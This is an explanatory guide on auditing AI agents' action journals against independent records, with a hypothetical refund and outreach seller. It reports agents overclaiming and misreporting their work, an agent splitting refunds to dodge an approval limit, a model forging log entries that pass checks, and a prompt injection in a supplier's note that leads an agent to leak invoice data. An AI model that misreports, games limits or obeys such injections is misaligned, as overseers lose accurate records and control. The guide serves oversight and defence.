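Agents' summaries of their own work leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared the reports from 5,115 sessions with the logs and found that a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Much of the omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But an operator who builds the journal from an agent's closing summaries will miss most tool calls.

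Agents also misstate what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

A journal entry can be wrong even when the agent reports its call accurately, because software may change the call before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real use. One tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Escape sequences are character combinations with a special meaning, often beginning with a backslash. When the tool changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases.

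This fault is less likely in a refund call with an amount and a payment number than in a long email with unusual characters. In both cases, the journal should copy the action from the system that carried it out.

### Comparing the journal with an independent record

The seller's independent record for refunds is the payment provider's statement. Suppose the journal for March has 1,400 entries for paid refunds and the statement has 1,403 refunds. The operator matches them by the key that identifies each payment, then compares the accounts and amounts:

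| Result | Number | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Key, account and amount match | 1,396 | The entry describes the payment correctly |
| Key matches but amount differs | 2 | The entry was false, or somebody changed it later |
| Entry has no payment | 2 | The payment failed or appears on April's statement |
| Payment has no entry | 5 | The entry was lost, or an employee paid through the same account |

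The totals differ by only three, but nine cases need an explanation. The operator has to check each journal entry against the payments and each payment against the journal, because starting only from the journal would never uncover the five payments without entries.

Refused refunds don't appear on the statement, so the operator has to compare their journal entries with the refund inbox. The operator also can't use the statement to check the agent's recorded reason or confidence.

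In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. The program that passes messages between a model and its tools, called a harness, usually writes the log as well. They made one harness leave the model's reply out of 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. Comparing the records with a separate ledger of the messages and processes, which the harness could not change, exposed all 28.

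The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed a gap.

Reading more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked readers which records had been altered:

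| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Before starting the runs in another test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing records with the ledger. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

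They then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false statements that would pass. It succeeded 35 times by repeating genuine sentences from the record. After they changed the rules so that each sentence in the ledger could match only once, all 50 new attempts failed. The seller needs the same restriction, or two journal entries could match the same payment.

A message log isn't enough if the harness also gives the model false results. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the record and the message log. The ledger revealed the change because it had separately logged that the test process had failed. For a refund, the payment provider's statement provides this separate check, since it shows whether money moved and not just whether a tool reported success.

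These experiments covered five harnesses and coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes. Dai and colleagues also inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Operators should therefore expect to set up the second record themselves.

### Interceptors and fidelity scores

Vispute and Kadam add such a record to their Agent Execution Record. Their design has three interceptors, programs that log what the agent does without relying on its account:

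- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
- A monitor in the command line logs every command before it runs.
- A file watcher logs which files appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After each session, a separate program compares them with the agent's record. It looks for calls that appear in only one of the two, then checks whether the tool names and inputs match.

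The check on inputs would catch the agent that reported searching Montreal when its tool call specified Ashburn, because the program compares the region in the entry with the region in the call. Counting calls would miss the mistake, since both records would contain one search.

The program summarises the comparison as a fidelity score between 0 and 1 and writes the score to the record, so the agent can't set its own score. The score combines how many calls the record covers, how often tool names match, and how many calls are invented or hidden. Vispute and Kadam don't list a separate rate for mismatched inputs, such as the Montreal error. An operator should report that rate too.

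The match rate also doesn't show which call was wrong. If 19 of 20 calls match, the rate is 0.95 whether the mismatch was a harmless look-up or a $600 payment. The seller should investigate every mismatched payment, whatever the overall rate.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against labelling anything simply "verified". The record should show who checked it, what evidence they used and how separate they were from the agent. The interceptors in Vispute and Kadam's design are separate from the agent and can catch its false reports, but they run on the operator's own systems, so an outside auditor still has to trust the operator's setup.

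Their full evaluation, still planned as of March 2026, would measure average fidelity, the types of mismatch, and whether more complex investigations scored lower. Experts would also rate the agent's stated intent in 50 steps. The fidelity score is a promising design, but its error rate is unknown until someone publishes such results.

### What makes a claim about an agent auditable

Firms make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues argued in October 2026 that nobody can check such a claim until the firm specifies four things:

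- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Before opening a log, a reviewer should check whether the claim being made can be audited, and "our agent is safe" fails that check. The approach comes from professional auditing, where an auditor confirms that suitable criteria and evidence exist before accepting the work.

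An auditor marks the claim that every action followed a policy as *contradicted* if even one violation is proven. The auditor marks it as *supported* only if evidence shows that the records are complete and that every action complied. Otherwise, the auditor marks it as *undecidable* and names the missing record.

#### The email case

The earlier example of an email to a press address comes from a longer hypothetical case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao and colleagues narrow the firm's claim about external emails to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

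Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission before the agent sends the email. The permission must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, so nobody can swap the document afterwards. One permission can cover several documents for the same recipient.

The auditor compares three records. The agent writes its own log, a separate authorization server records permissions, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

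| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names permission g-5531 | A person approved it for this recipient and attachment | Delivered four seconds after approval; recipient and hash match | Complied |
| tx-23 | Contains a confirmation in the chat window | Complete log, but no permission | Delivered to a press address | Violated P-7 |
| tx-31 | Names no permission | Log for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |

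Email tx-19 complied because three separately written records agree. That settles one email but not the claim about the whole month.

The confirmation for tx-23 shows only that someone using the employee's account clicked a button in the agent's own interface, so it can't replace the missing permission. This one email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. It doesn't show what the employee meant to approve or who is legally responsible.

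The permission for tx-31 might have been in the lost log, so the missing record doesn't show that the email was unapproved. The auditor should report the loss as a record-keeping failure and leave open whether the email was a violation.

The gateway also shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, although the log is signed and valid. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Without tx-23, no one could decide the March claim until the firm resolved both this email and tx-31.

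#### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this case:

- **Independent coverage.** The auditor needs evidence that would reveal an action missing from the agent's log, such as a gateway that every email has to pass through.
- **Approval of the details.** The evidence must show that a person approved the specific action, including details such as the recipient and attachment.
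- **Completeness as well as integrity.** Valid hashes and signatures on the agent's entries don't show that it recorded every action.

Their proofs compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both, but the claim is true only in the first. No rule based only on this log can distinguish the two histories, so an honest auditor has to answer "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are also identical.

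The proofs assume that independent records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can be made to invent entries too. The conclusion that the agent's log is insufficient still holds, and auditors have another reason to check entries against outside records.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the claim is supported, because there may be a route around the mail gateway, for instance. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on a real agent, but they propose testing it by planting known violations, deleting some records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

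The seller can apply the method to its claim that a supervisor approves every refund above $200. An auditable version would be: "For every refund above $200 that the agent paid in March, a supervisor approved the account and amount before payment, as refund policy 5 requires." The payment provider supplies the list of payments, and the approval system supplies the approvals.

The $240 refund in entry D-0312 complied because the supervisor approved it at 11:20, before the payment went through at 11:22. But the claim would still hold if the agent had split another $240 refund into two payments of $120. To rule that out, the seller has to make the claim cover the total paid to each account.

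### What one implementation cost

A tool called AEGIS either allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and it adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation, and 99% were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A remote server could add more delay.

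AEGIS wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. If the seller's agent made 30,000 tool calls a month, that rate would produce 360 false alarms. The actual number could be very different, because a refund call with fixed fields looks nothing like those queries.

AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set built from documented techniques. These results show that one tool worked quickly on curated tests, but not how well it would handle new attacks or a firm's normal traffic. *Auditable Agents*, which Yuan and Zhao also co-wrote, acknowledges that independent replication would make the case stronger.

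AEGIS can't record a call that bypasses it. A fast, signed log therefore still needs comparison with the payment statement.

### Who should hold the journal and who may read it

The operator is responsible for the agent's performance and so has a motive to make the journal look good. It should therefore be able to query entries but not change them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in a security catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One divides sensitive duties between people, and the other protects audit records against unauthorized changes and deletion.

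At the seller, the agent could have permission only to add entries. The IT security team would run the storage, and a separate service would hold the signing key. The finance team would download the payment statement directly from the provider so the operator couldn't edit it before the comparison.

A small firm may have only one administrator for all these systems, so internal separation offers little protection. Regularly depositing the latest code with an outside accountant is then especially useful.

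FINOS distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records whose alteration a third party can detect. It recommends that outsiders be able to check records without privileged access to the firm's systems. The seller could give its auditor an exported copy of the journal, the public key and access to the deposited codes. The auditor should get the payment statement from the provider, not from the seller.

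Different readers need different parts of the journal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving developers detailed records of runs and errors, and auditors the policy versions, permissions and overrides. A person affected by a decision should see only the action that concerns them, the stated reason, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. A customer who asks why she was refused would see her own entry, without other customers' data or the agent's full working text.

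Support staff need to look up one customer at a time, while the operator can usually study patterns without seeing names. The seller should log who opens individual entries, since a searchable record of customers' complaints is sensitive.

Erasing personal data can conflict with preserving the chain, because if the seller deletes an old entry, every later check will report a break. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the sensitive content in encrypted form and computing the chain from a hash of the content together with the decision. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content and adds a record of the erasure, and the remaining codes still match.

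An auditor can then still confirm what the decision was. But if the customer's message contained the only evidence of a product fault, nobody can check the fault exception again. The seller should finish its outcome reviews before it erases the text.

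## How do operators find patterns across thousands of entries?

An operator can confirm that the agent got one refund wrong by comparing a single entry with the payment provider's statement. To learn whether the agent makes the same mistake every week, the operator has to query all the entries together.

### Questions for the whole journal

Vispute and Kadam list questions about their database agent that require data from more than one run, such as how often it changes its plan after the first step, how often an expert disagrees when its confidence is below 0.7, and what evidence most often precedes a wrong diagnosis. They plan to test ten such questions. They expect to answer all ten from structured records in seconds, but only two to four from traces or saved state, with significant custom work.

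The seller can adapt all three questions. Its refund agent doesn't write numbered plans, but the journal links each blocked attempt to its next action, which also shows when the agent changes its plan. The results below are invented.

| Query | Result | What the operator would do |
|---|---|---|
| When the payment system blocked a refund above $200, how often did the agent split it into smaller payments? | 9 of 60 | Apply the limit to the total paid to each account |
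| When confidence was below 0.7, how often did supervisors overturn the decision? | Fault exceptions: 45 of 100. Within the limit: 1 of 50 | Keep reviewing fault exceptions; let a program check the dates of the others |
| When a fault exception proved wrong, how often had the agent skipped the list of affected accounts? | 24 of 30 | Find out how often it skips the list when it is right |

The 24 out of 30 needs to be compared with the cases the agent got right, because it might skip the list just as often in those. Suppose it skipped the list in 10 of the 50 fault exceptions that proved right. It was then wrong in 24 of the 34 cases where it skipped the list (71%) and in 6 of the 46 where it opened the list (13%). That difference justifies making the look-up compulsory, but it doesn't prove that skipping the list caused the errors, because the agent may skip it mostly in confusing cases.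 The operator should check whether errors fall after the change.

### Comparing versions and customer groups

FINOS recommends monitoring agents for unusual decisions, rising error rates and bias between customer groups, but leaves the choice of statistics to the firm. Most operators will start with simple rates, such as the share of refund requests that the agent refuses. As with confidence, each type of decision needs its own rate. If the error rate for refund decisions doubles from 5% to 10%, the rate across all 10,000 decisions rises by only one percentage point, because the other 8,000 concern emails.

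Small groups produce extreme rates by chance. If the agent refuses three of twelve requests from charities, the refusal rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%. An operator who sorts customer groups by refusal rate will find mostly small groups at both ends of the list.

Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a difference counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.125% of the time. With this correction, the operator will miss more of the real but modest differences.

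A change in the mix of cases can make a better agent look worse. Suppose the seller replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 just before a long outage, and someone checks 400 random refund decisions from each version:

| | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests: right | 285 of 300 (95%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |
| Claimed faults: right | 62 of 100 (62%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| All requests: right | 347 of 400 (87%) | 332 of 400 (83%) |

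The new version did better on both kinds of request, but its overall accuracy fell because the outage doubled the share of difficult ones. To compare the versions fairly, the operator can apply the new version's accuracy to the old mix of cases:

0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 70% = 89.5%

On the same mix, the new version is about three points more accurate than the old one. With samples of this size, the improvement could be chance, but the drop from 87% to 83% is no reason to go back to version 3.2.

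Comparisons between customer groups can mislead when the firm knows the outcomes only of decisions that somebody reviewed. Suppose the agent is less confident about messages in Spanish, so supervisors review a larger share of them. They review 150 of 1,500 decisions on English messages and find 30 errors, and 200 of 500 decisions on Spanish messages and find 40. Dividing errors by all decisions gives 2% for English and 8% for Spanish, so the agent appears to do much worse in Spanish. Dividing by reviewed decisions gives 20% for both. Neither calculation includes errors in unreviewed decisions, so the firm needs to review a random sample from each group.

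Complaints can't replace that sample, because a customer writing in a second language may be less likely to contest a wrong refusal, which would make the agent's record for that group look better than it is. A higher refusal rate doesn't prove unfair treatment, since one group may ask longer after renewal. The operator should compare customers who asked at similar times for similar reasons, then rerun some cases with only the language changed.

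### Changes over time

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps the operator decide whether a change from one week to the next needs an explanation. The operator plots the weekly rate and draws limits around its long-run average p, where n is the number of decisions in a week:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The seller makes about 460 refund decisions a week. If the agent normally refuses 20% of requests, the limits are 14.4% and 25.6%. The operator can ignore a week with a 24% refusal rate but should investigate one at 28%.

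A stable rate crosses these limits by chance about once in 370 weeks, so an operator who watches 50 charts should expect a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. The formula also assumes that requests are independent of each other, but one outage can cause a hundred similar requests at once. A slow drift from 20% to 23% may never cross a limit, so the operator should also look for long runs on one side of the average. The probability that any given eight consecutive weeks all fall above the average by chance is about 1 in 256.

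Ordinary variation can be larger than the effect of a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases by OpenAI, where they work. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods, which explains some of the variation. An operator who compares only the week before a release with the week after may therefore credit the new version with a change that would have happened anyway.

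### Why flagged cases need a random sample beside them

Flags mostly catch the kinds of error that somebody expected. Suppose the seller's rules flag 400 of the month's 8,000 outreach decisions, and reviewers find 60 errors in those 400. The operator can't tell from this how many errors are in the other 7,600.

To estimate how many decisions are wrong, the operator draws 300 at random from the month's 8,000, including decisions not to email. A salesperson checks each against the written criteria for a suitable prospect and finds six errors, or 2%. At that rate, about 160 decisions a month are wrong.

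The approximation that gave the margin for the seller's 82% accuracy figure works badly when errors are this rare. With no errors in the sample, it would even give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval handles small counts better:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 70 to 340 wrong decisions among the 8,000. The flags found 60 of them, so they probably missed about 100, though the number could be anywhere from 10 to 280. If the operator checked 1,200 decisions and again found 2% wrong, the range for all wrong decisions would narrow to about 110 to 240.

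Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many records someone must check without finding a problem to rule out a rate of 5% or more. If a human reader catches 80% of problems, the answer is about 75 records:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05

A program that catches only half needs about 120.

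A random sample is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If the agent emails four opted-out people a month, a sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including any of them. The automatic check against the opt-out list will find these emails. For rare cases that need human judgement, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading a larger share of the rare group.

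The operator then has to weight the results. If the salesperson checks 100 of the 200 decisions about large firms and 200 of the other 7,800, each error found in the first group counts as 2 in the month's total, and each error found in the second counts as 39. Mohl and colleagues weighted their results this way because they had deliberately read more of the records that their software flagged.

### Grouping free-text reasons

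Operators can count reason codes with a database query, but they need another method to find patterns in the agent's sentences. Clustering software usually turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then groups the texts whose lists are closest. *Clio* (2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, the system recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

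Real data may not have one correct grouping. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that its clusters were stable on most datasets but not on insurance conversations, which could be sorted by task or by type of business. In the same paper, when GPT-4.1 went through conversations one at a time and gave each an existing label or a new one, the groups depended on the order of the data. On one shopping dataset, the model put everything into "Online Shopping and Purchase". *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found that asking a model to group error reports in a single prompt worked only with strong models and small datasets. Adding reports to the groups step by step was more reliable.

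If the seller's software puts "locked out for a week" and "pages loaded slowly" into one cluster called "outages", the operator could miss that the agent pays refunds for slow pages, which the policy doesn't cover. The operator should shuffle the entries, run the clustering again and check which clusters reappear. Clusters are most useful for suggesting new reason codes, which the operator can define precisely and then count.

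### Asking a language model about the journal

An operator who pastes the journal into a language model and asks what is going wrong may get an unreliable answer. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count and compare items in long texts, such as finding which label was most common or how the labels changed after a certain date. At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. If an entry takes 300 tokens, that length holds about 430 entries, or less than two days of the seller's decisions.

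Most of the difficulty lay in combining the items. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct label for every item, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points in the four models they tested. Some models also reached their token limit while reasoning, and others refused to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got about half of those right. Newer models may do better, but a database can count labels without these errors.

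A model answers questions about data much more accurately when it can query a database. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) compared an agent that had database tools with ChatGPT, which had the table in its prompt. Each was asked 25 questions about patient data, five times each. The agent answered correctly 66.4% of the time and ChatGPT 12.0%. The agent still got about one answer in three wrong, on questions that mostly asked for counts, percentages or comparisons between groups.

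Results on business records are similar. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) asked nine models 33 questions, three times each, about a fictional firm's sales records, support tickets and recorded calls. Of 891 runs, 561 produced a correct answer and 119 a wrong one. In another 99, the model wrongly reported that it could not answer, and most of the rest ended before it had answered. The follow-up, *Era by Eon* (2026), reports that the models were right in 92.6% of runs when they only had to select records by a condition, but in 3.7% when they had to chain several look-ups. "How many refunds did the agent refuse in March?" is the first kind of question, while "Did customers whose refunds it refused after the outage cancel more often?" is closer to the second.

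The models in that test could reach the records only through fixed tools. According to the follow-up, a script can page through thousands of records and do the calculation directly, so the operator should let the model write and run code.

A model can write correct code that doesn't answer the operator's question. In *SynthCorp* (2026), more than a third of runs failed when the model received a database's structure without the firm's business rules. Agents also used a partial or outdated table when a better one was available. Similar mistakes can happen with the seller's journal because it adds corrections as new records. A model that isn't told this may count a refund as right after a reviewer has marked it wrong. The operator should write down how the records relate to each other, and should read the query as well as the answer.

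### Having a model label each entry

It is safer to have the model read one entry at a time and answer a fixed question, such as "Does the customer describe a fault?", and then have the database count the answers. Researchers use the term "scanner" for a program that looks for one pattern in each record.

Scanners do well when the pattern is obvious. Dubois and colleagues built one to detect agents refusing a task, and its choice among four labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of cases. Mohl and colleagues looked for subtler problems in tests of AI agents. A scanner using GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of the records in which an agent could have passed by guessing. A scanner using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only an estimated 17% of the records in which a broken tool had interfered with the test. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the human graders could see the scanners' output,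 which may have influenced their labels.

Even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more false flags than real ones. On broken tools, GPT-5.4 caught 74% of real problems and correctly passed 89% of the other records. Suppose a scanner with the same accuracy checks the seller's 10,000 entries, 300 of which have the problem. It will flag 222 of the 300, plus 1,067 of the other 9,700. An operator who counts all 1,289 flags as real will think the problem is about four times as common as it is.

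If the operator has measured both error rates on the seller's own entries, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged + share correctly passed − 1) / (share caught + share correctly passed − 1)

= (0.1289 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.03

Each new label needs its own test against human judgement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested models against human coders before using them to label 17,930 turns of conversation. One model passed on most labels but failed on two rare ones, which required deciding whether an idea came from the person or the agent, so Claude Sonnet 5 handled those instead. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared six models with three people on fifty transcripts and found the models more consistent than the people. According to the paper, people still have to choose what to look for, define it and label a small reference set. At the seller,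 the head of support could do this for refunds.

### Reports that a model writes

Some systems also look for patterns that nobody has specified. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of agent. "Scouts" read a sample of traces and suggest hypotheses, and "investigators" test each hypothesis on every trace. The report gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites the traces behind it, so readers can check the findings.

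Manglik and colleagues gave the reports to professional engineers and asked them to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The unmodified agent passed 27.0% of its tasks. Six engineers with these reports raised the pass rate to 57.4% on average. Six others, who had reports from a simpler system, raised it to 43.2%. On a harder set of office tasks, the scores were 20.5% with these reports and 18.4% with the simpler system's, a difference that could be due to chance.

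Every group of engineers had a report, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the reports and how much from the engineers' own skill. A version of the experiment that used a coding agent instead of engineers suggests that much of the gain is possible without a report. The agent raised the pass rate from about 42% to 78% without seeing a report or any traces, and to 84% with the reports from *Insights Generator*.

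When twelve experts rated the individual findings, the two systems' reports scored almost the same, and the experts often disagreed with each other. An average run cost $44 and took 48 minutes. The seller could afford a monthly run, provided that someone reruns the counts and opens a few of the cited entries before changing the agent.

### Replaying old cases before a release

Before a release, the operator reruns checked refunds to recalibrate confidence, and the same refunds can show whether a fix works. Vispute and Kadam propose "mock replay", in which a new model or prompt works through a recorded case using the recorded tool results. A program then compares the old and new runs at each step and in their final decision. Replaying a batch of cases shows how often the decision changes. The cases need known outcomes because an unchanged decision may still be wrong.

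Mock replay fails when the new version needs data that the old one never looked up. Suppose the seller requires the new version to check the list of affected accounts, then replays the 80 fault exceptions that somebody has checked. In 34 of them, the old version never opened the list, so there is no recorded result to return. Those 34 include 24 of the 30 wrong decisions, the cases the fix is meant to correct. To replay them, the operator needs a copy of the incident system as it stood on the day of each decision, because today's version may include facts that nobody knew then.

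Another option is to have a language model invent the missing tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI staff using a coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. For refunds, though, operators need the correct list of affected accounts, and a simulated list can be realistic but wrong.

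Williams and colleagues also compared replay forecasts with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had the upcoming model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the forecasts had predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would not change.

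The worst forecast was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. An operator should therefore replay the current version too. If its replayed decisions differ from those in the journal by more than they usually vary between runs, the operator should fix the test system first.

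Customers in recorded conversations also can't react to a new reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank uses simulated customers and simulated tool results instead. Across four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers were far too talkative, with only 22% using 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

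Nubank then used simulation to choose a new model for a broader card agent, screening 29 configurations in more than 16,000 conversations. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. The simulation did not test the bank's own systems, so problems such as slow responses or wrongly updated records could appear only in live use.

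A live trial on a small share of requests is a sensible last step for the seller too, but it needs a different measure of success, because an agent that approved every refund would please customers and rarely send them to a human. During the trial, the seller should draw a random sample of decisions from the old and new versions and compare how many were right.

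## Which decisions should be flagged, and how well do people review them?

The operator can estimate how often the agent is wrong from a random sample, but sampling stops very few individual mistakes. To stop more of them, the operator sets triggers that flag certain entries as exceptions, and a person reviews each one. This works only if the triggers flag mistaken decisions and the reviewer recognises the mistakes. In most studies, reviewers miss a large share of the errors they are shown.

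### What can trigger a flag

| Trigger | Example from outreach | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | Third email to the same person in a month | Harm that no rule covers |
| Low confidence | Agent states 0.60 | Confident mistakes |
| High stakes | Prospect is a chain with 200 shops | Small errors that recur in thousands of cases |
| Unusual case | First prospect in a new country | Mistakes the agent makes routinely |
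| Conflicting evidence | Two sources disagree about the firm's size | Sources that agree but are out of date |
| Complaint | Recipient asks the firm to stop writing | Bad emails that people silently delete, and suitable prospects who never got one |
| Second model's judgement | Model finds a claim in the email that the evidence doesn't support | Errors that both models make |

A program can settle some of these cases by itself, such as an email to someone who has opted out. The operator should save reviewers for cases that need judgement.

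Rules that check one action at a time can also miss a forbidden result reached through steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only a rule that tracks where the file's contents came from would flag the request.

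Triggers based on stakes can easily cover too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. Every email to a prospect is external and irreversible, so the seller would have to review all 3,000 emails a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises a narrower proposal from Microsoft, which argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The seller could follow this by flagging emails to large firms and setting a confidence threshold based on the cost of a review.

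For unfamiliar cases, the operator can use a rule from fraud detection. Under the rule in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), human analysts keep handling cases until random audits with known outcomes support automating them. If the seller started writing to prospects in Portugal, a salesperson would review all those decisions until enough of the outcomes were known.

A second model is the most flexible trigger because it can read the email itself. But Kaddour and colleagues found that models often share blind spots, so a second model works best with a narrow question, such as whether each claim in the email appears in the evidence.

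### One flagged email

In this invented example, the agent considers a bakery with six employees. The seller's rules forbid outreach to existing customers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April, 09:12 | Agent decides to email the owner. Reason code: fits size criteria. Confidence: 0.88 |
| 09:12 | Program finds that the prospect list describes the bakery as independent, but its website names a parent company. Flag: conflicting evidence. Mail gateway holds the email |
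| 10:40 | Reviewer reads the evidence and the outreach rules, looks up the parent company, and records "do not send: parent is a customer" |
| 10:43 | Reviewer sees the agent's decision and reason for the first time. Verdict: agent wrong. Error code: existing customer |
| 10:45 | Reviewer cancels the email and links the bakery to its parent in the customer database |
| 12 May | Parent's account manager confirms that the bakery uses its subscription. Outcome: reviewer right |

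The queue also contains decisions not to email, so the reviewer can't guess at 10:40 what the agent decided. The entry keeps the agent's original decision after the correction, so the operator can still count that decision as an error at 0.88.

Cancelling the email fixes one mistake. The operator then searches the journal for other prospects whose websites name a parent company and finds 14 emails, three of which went to existing customers. A new instruction to check for parent companies will prevent more errors than the review did. The outcome in May is a check on the reviewer. If it had shown that the bakery left its parent years ago, the agent would have been right and the reviewer wrong.

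### What the queue achieves in a month

Suppose that in a later month 2% of the 8,000 outreach decisions are wrong. The seller's triggers flag 75% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 392 | 512 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 7,448 | 7,488 |
| All decisions | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |

The triggers flag only one in twenty correct decisions, but 77% of the decisions they flag are still correct. A reviewer who approves every flagged decision will therefore be right that often.

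If reviewers spot half of the flagged errors, the seller fixes 60 of the 160:

share of errors fixed = share flagged × share spotted = 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%

Of the 100 errors that remain, 40 never reached a reviewer and reviewers missed the other 60. The seller would fix 80 errors if the triggers flagged every error and the reviewers stayed the same, or 120 if the triggers stayed the same and reviewers caught every flagged error. Better reviewing would therefore fix more errors than better flagging in this case.

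Widening the triggers is the easier change, but it may not help. If the seller lowers its thresholds until the triggers flag 90% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, the queue grows from 512 cases to 928. Reviewers who still spot half the errors in the queue fix 72, which is 12 more corrections for 416 more reviews. If the extra work tires them and they spot only 40%, they fix about 58, fewer than the 60 they fixed before. The wider triggers help only if reviewers still spot more than about 42%.

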